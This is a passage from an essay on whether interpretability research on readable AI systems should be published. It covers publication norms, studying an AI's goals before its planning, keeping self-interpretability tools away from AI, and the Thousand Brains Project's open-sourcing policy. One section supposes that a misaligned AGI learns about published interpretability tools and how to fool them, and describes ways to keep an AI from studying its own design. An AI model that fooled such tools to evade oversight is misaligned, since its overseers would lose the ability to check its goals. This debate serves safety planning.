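Caution may also affect who leads the field. A commenter on Soares's post worried that if cautious researchers slow down or stop sharing their work, the fastest progress will come from teams that share freely and believe more capable AI will be aligned automatically.

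Stephen Casper thinks people should often not do work that is too risky to publish, and that anyone who does it should have no financial stake in the result. Nanda also cares more about what researchers study than whether they publish it. His test is whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of the system. This test is easy to apply to a trick for training networks faster, but its result is unclear for a plainly coded AGI, because the same code is both the explanation and the capability.

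### Studying goals first and keeping the tools from AI

Another proposal is to study an AI's goals before studying how it plans. Knowing that the coded agent's target is the end of the level helps people decide whether to trust it, but doesn't make it any better at getting there. If researchers study its route-finding procedure, they may find a way to speed it up, which would help an agent with any goal.

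It is hard to study a system's goals separately from how the rest of it works, because a stored goal, if there is one, means little to someone who doesn't know how the program uses it. But researchers could at least start with the parts that seem to hold preferences, and stop once they know enough to judge those preferences. This is easier in a readable system, where engineers can put the goal in one file and the planner in another, than in a network that mixes the two.

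Some people also want to keep self-interpretability away from AI systems. A commenter on *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* suggests keeping the research off the internet, perhaps in an encrypted library on computers with no outside connection. Models learn from most of the public web, so people should assume that a misaligned AGI has learned about any published tool and how to fool it.

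This restriction would hinder research now, because researchers rely on AI for much of their work, including the audits in AuditBench. Developers could let an AI study only systems different from itself, but a useful discovery about one transformer often applies to another. They would also lose the self-reports that Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to give.

The rule would have to be stricter for a plainly coded AGI. Its developers would have to keep it from reading its own source code or any document that described its design, and from working out the design by experimenting on itself. But an AI that does AI research would probably need some of that knowledge. The rule is more realistic as a temporary measure until people have checked the system's goals.

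### The case for making everything public

The Thousand Brains Project has chosen the opposite policy for a system it considers readable. The project grew out of Numenta, a company co-founded by Jeff Hawkins. It is building Monty, an AI based on a theory of how the brain's cortex works. In *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing*, Viviane Clay explains why the project publishes its code, its training data and recordings of its research meetings.

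Clay doesn't believe a powerful technology would stay under one well-meaning group's control. She thinks people who want to do harm will get it anyway, so she would rather let everyone understand it, find its faults and develop defences. Publishing ideas well before Monty can use them gives safety researchers and governments time to prepare. Numenta has promised not to enforce its patents on the underlying work, and the project patents new findings mainly to stop others from claiming them and closing the technology off.

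She considers Monty easier to explain than deep learning, and expects this to make safeguards easier to add. Monty also doesn't need huge amounts of computing power, so more people can inspect it, but more people could also misuse it. Byrnes warned of the same risk with a cheap AGI.

A forum member called ash had heard the same reasoning about earlier technologies and thought it had repeatedly failed. In ash's view, face recognition had mostly served organisations with large resources, and voice cloning had helped criminals. Ash also argued that free software wouldn't give ordinary people equal power if the technology was mainly used in robots, because few people own factories. Clay agreed that many applications would need hardware that not everyone has, and that openness doesn't solve every problem, but she still thought somebody would build the technology whatever the project did.

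Another member argued that a project can guide people who copy its code. He had helped create a video game modification, and more than a hundred communities ran their own altered versions of it. When some of their changes spoiled the game, he put corrections into new releases that the communities wanted anyway. Most accepted them, but a minority refused.

A minority that refuses does little damage in a game, but one group that removes the safeguards from a powerful AI could be enough to cause a disaster, as ash pointed out. ash suggested developing models, testing them for dangerous uses and publishing the results, but releasing the models only after somebody else had begun making money from a similar system. Companies would have less reason to invest in such systems because they would expect a free competitor. But the published results would show rivals that the approach works, which may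 be the most useful thing they could learn.
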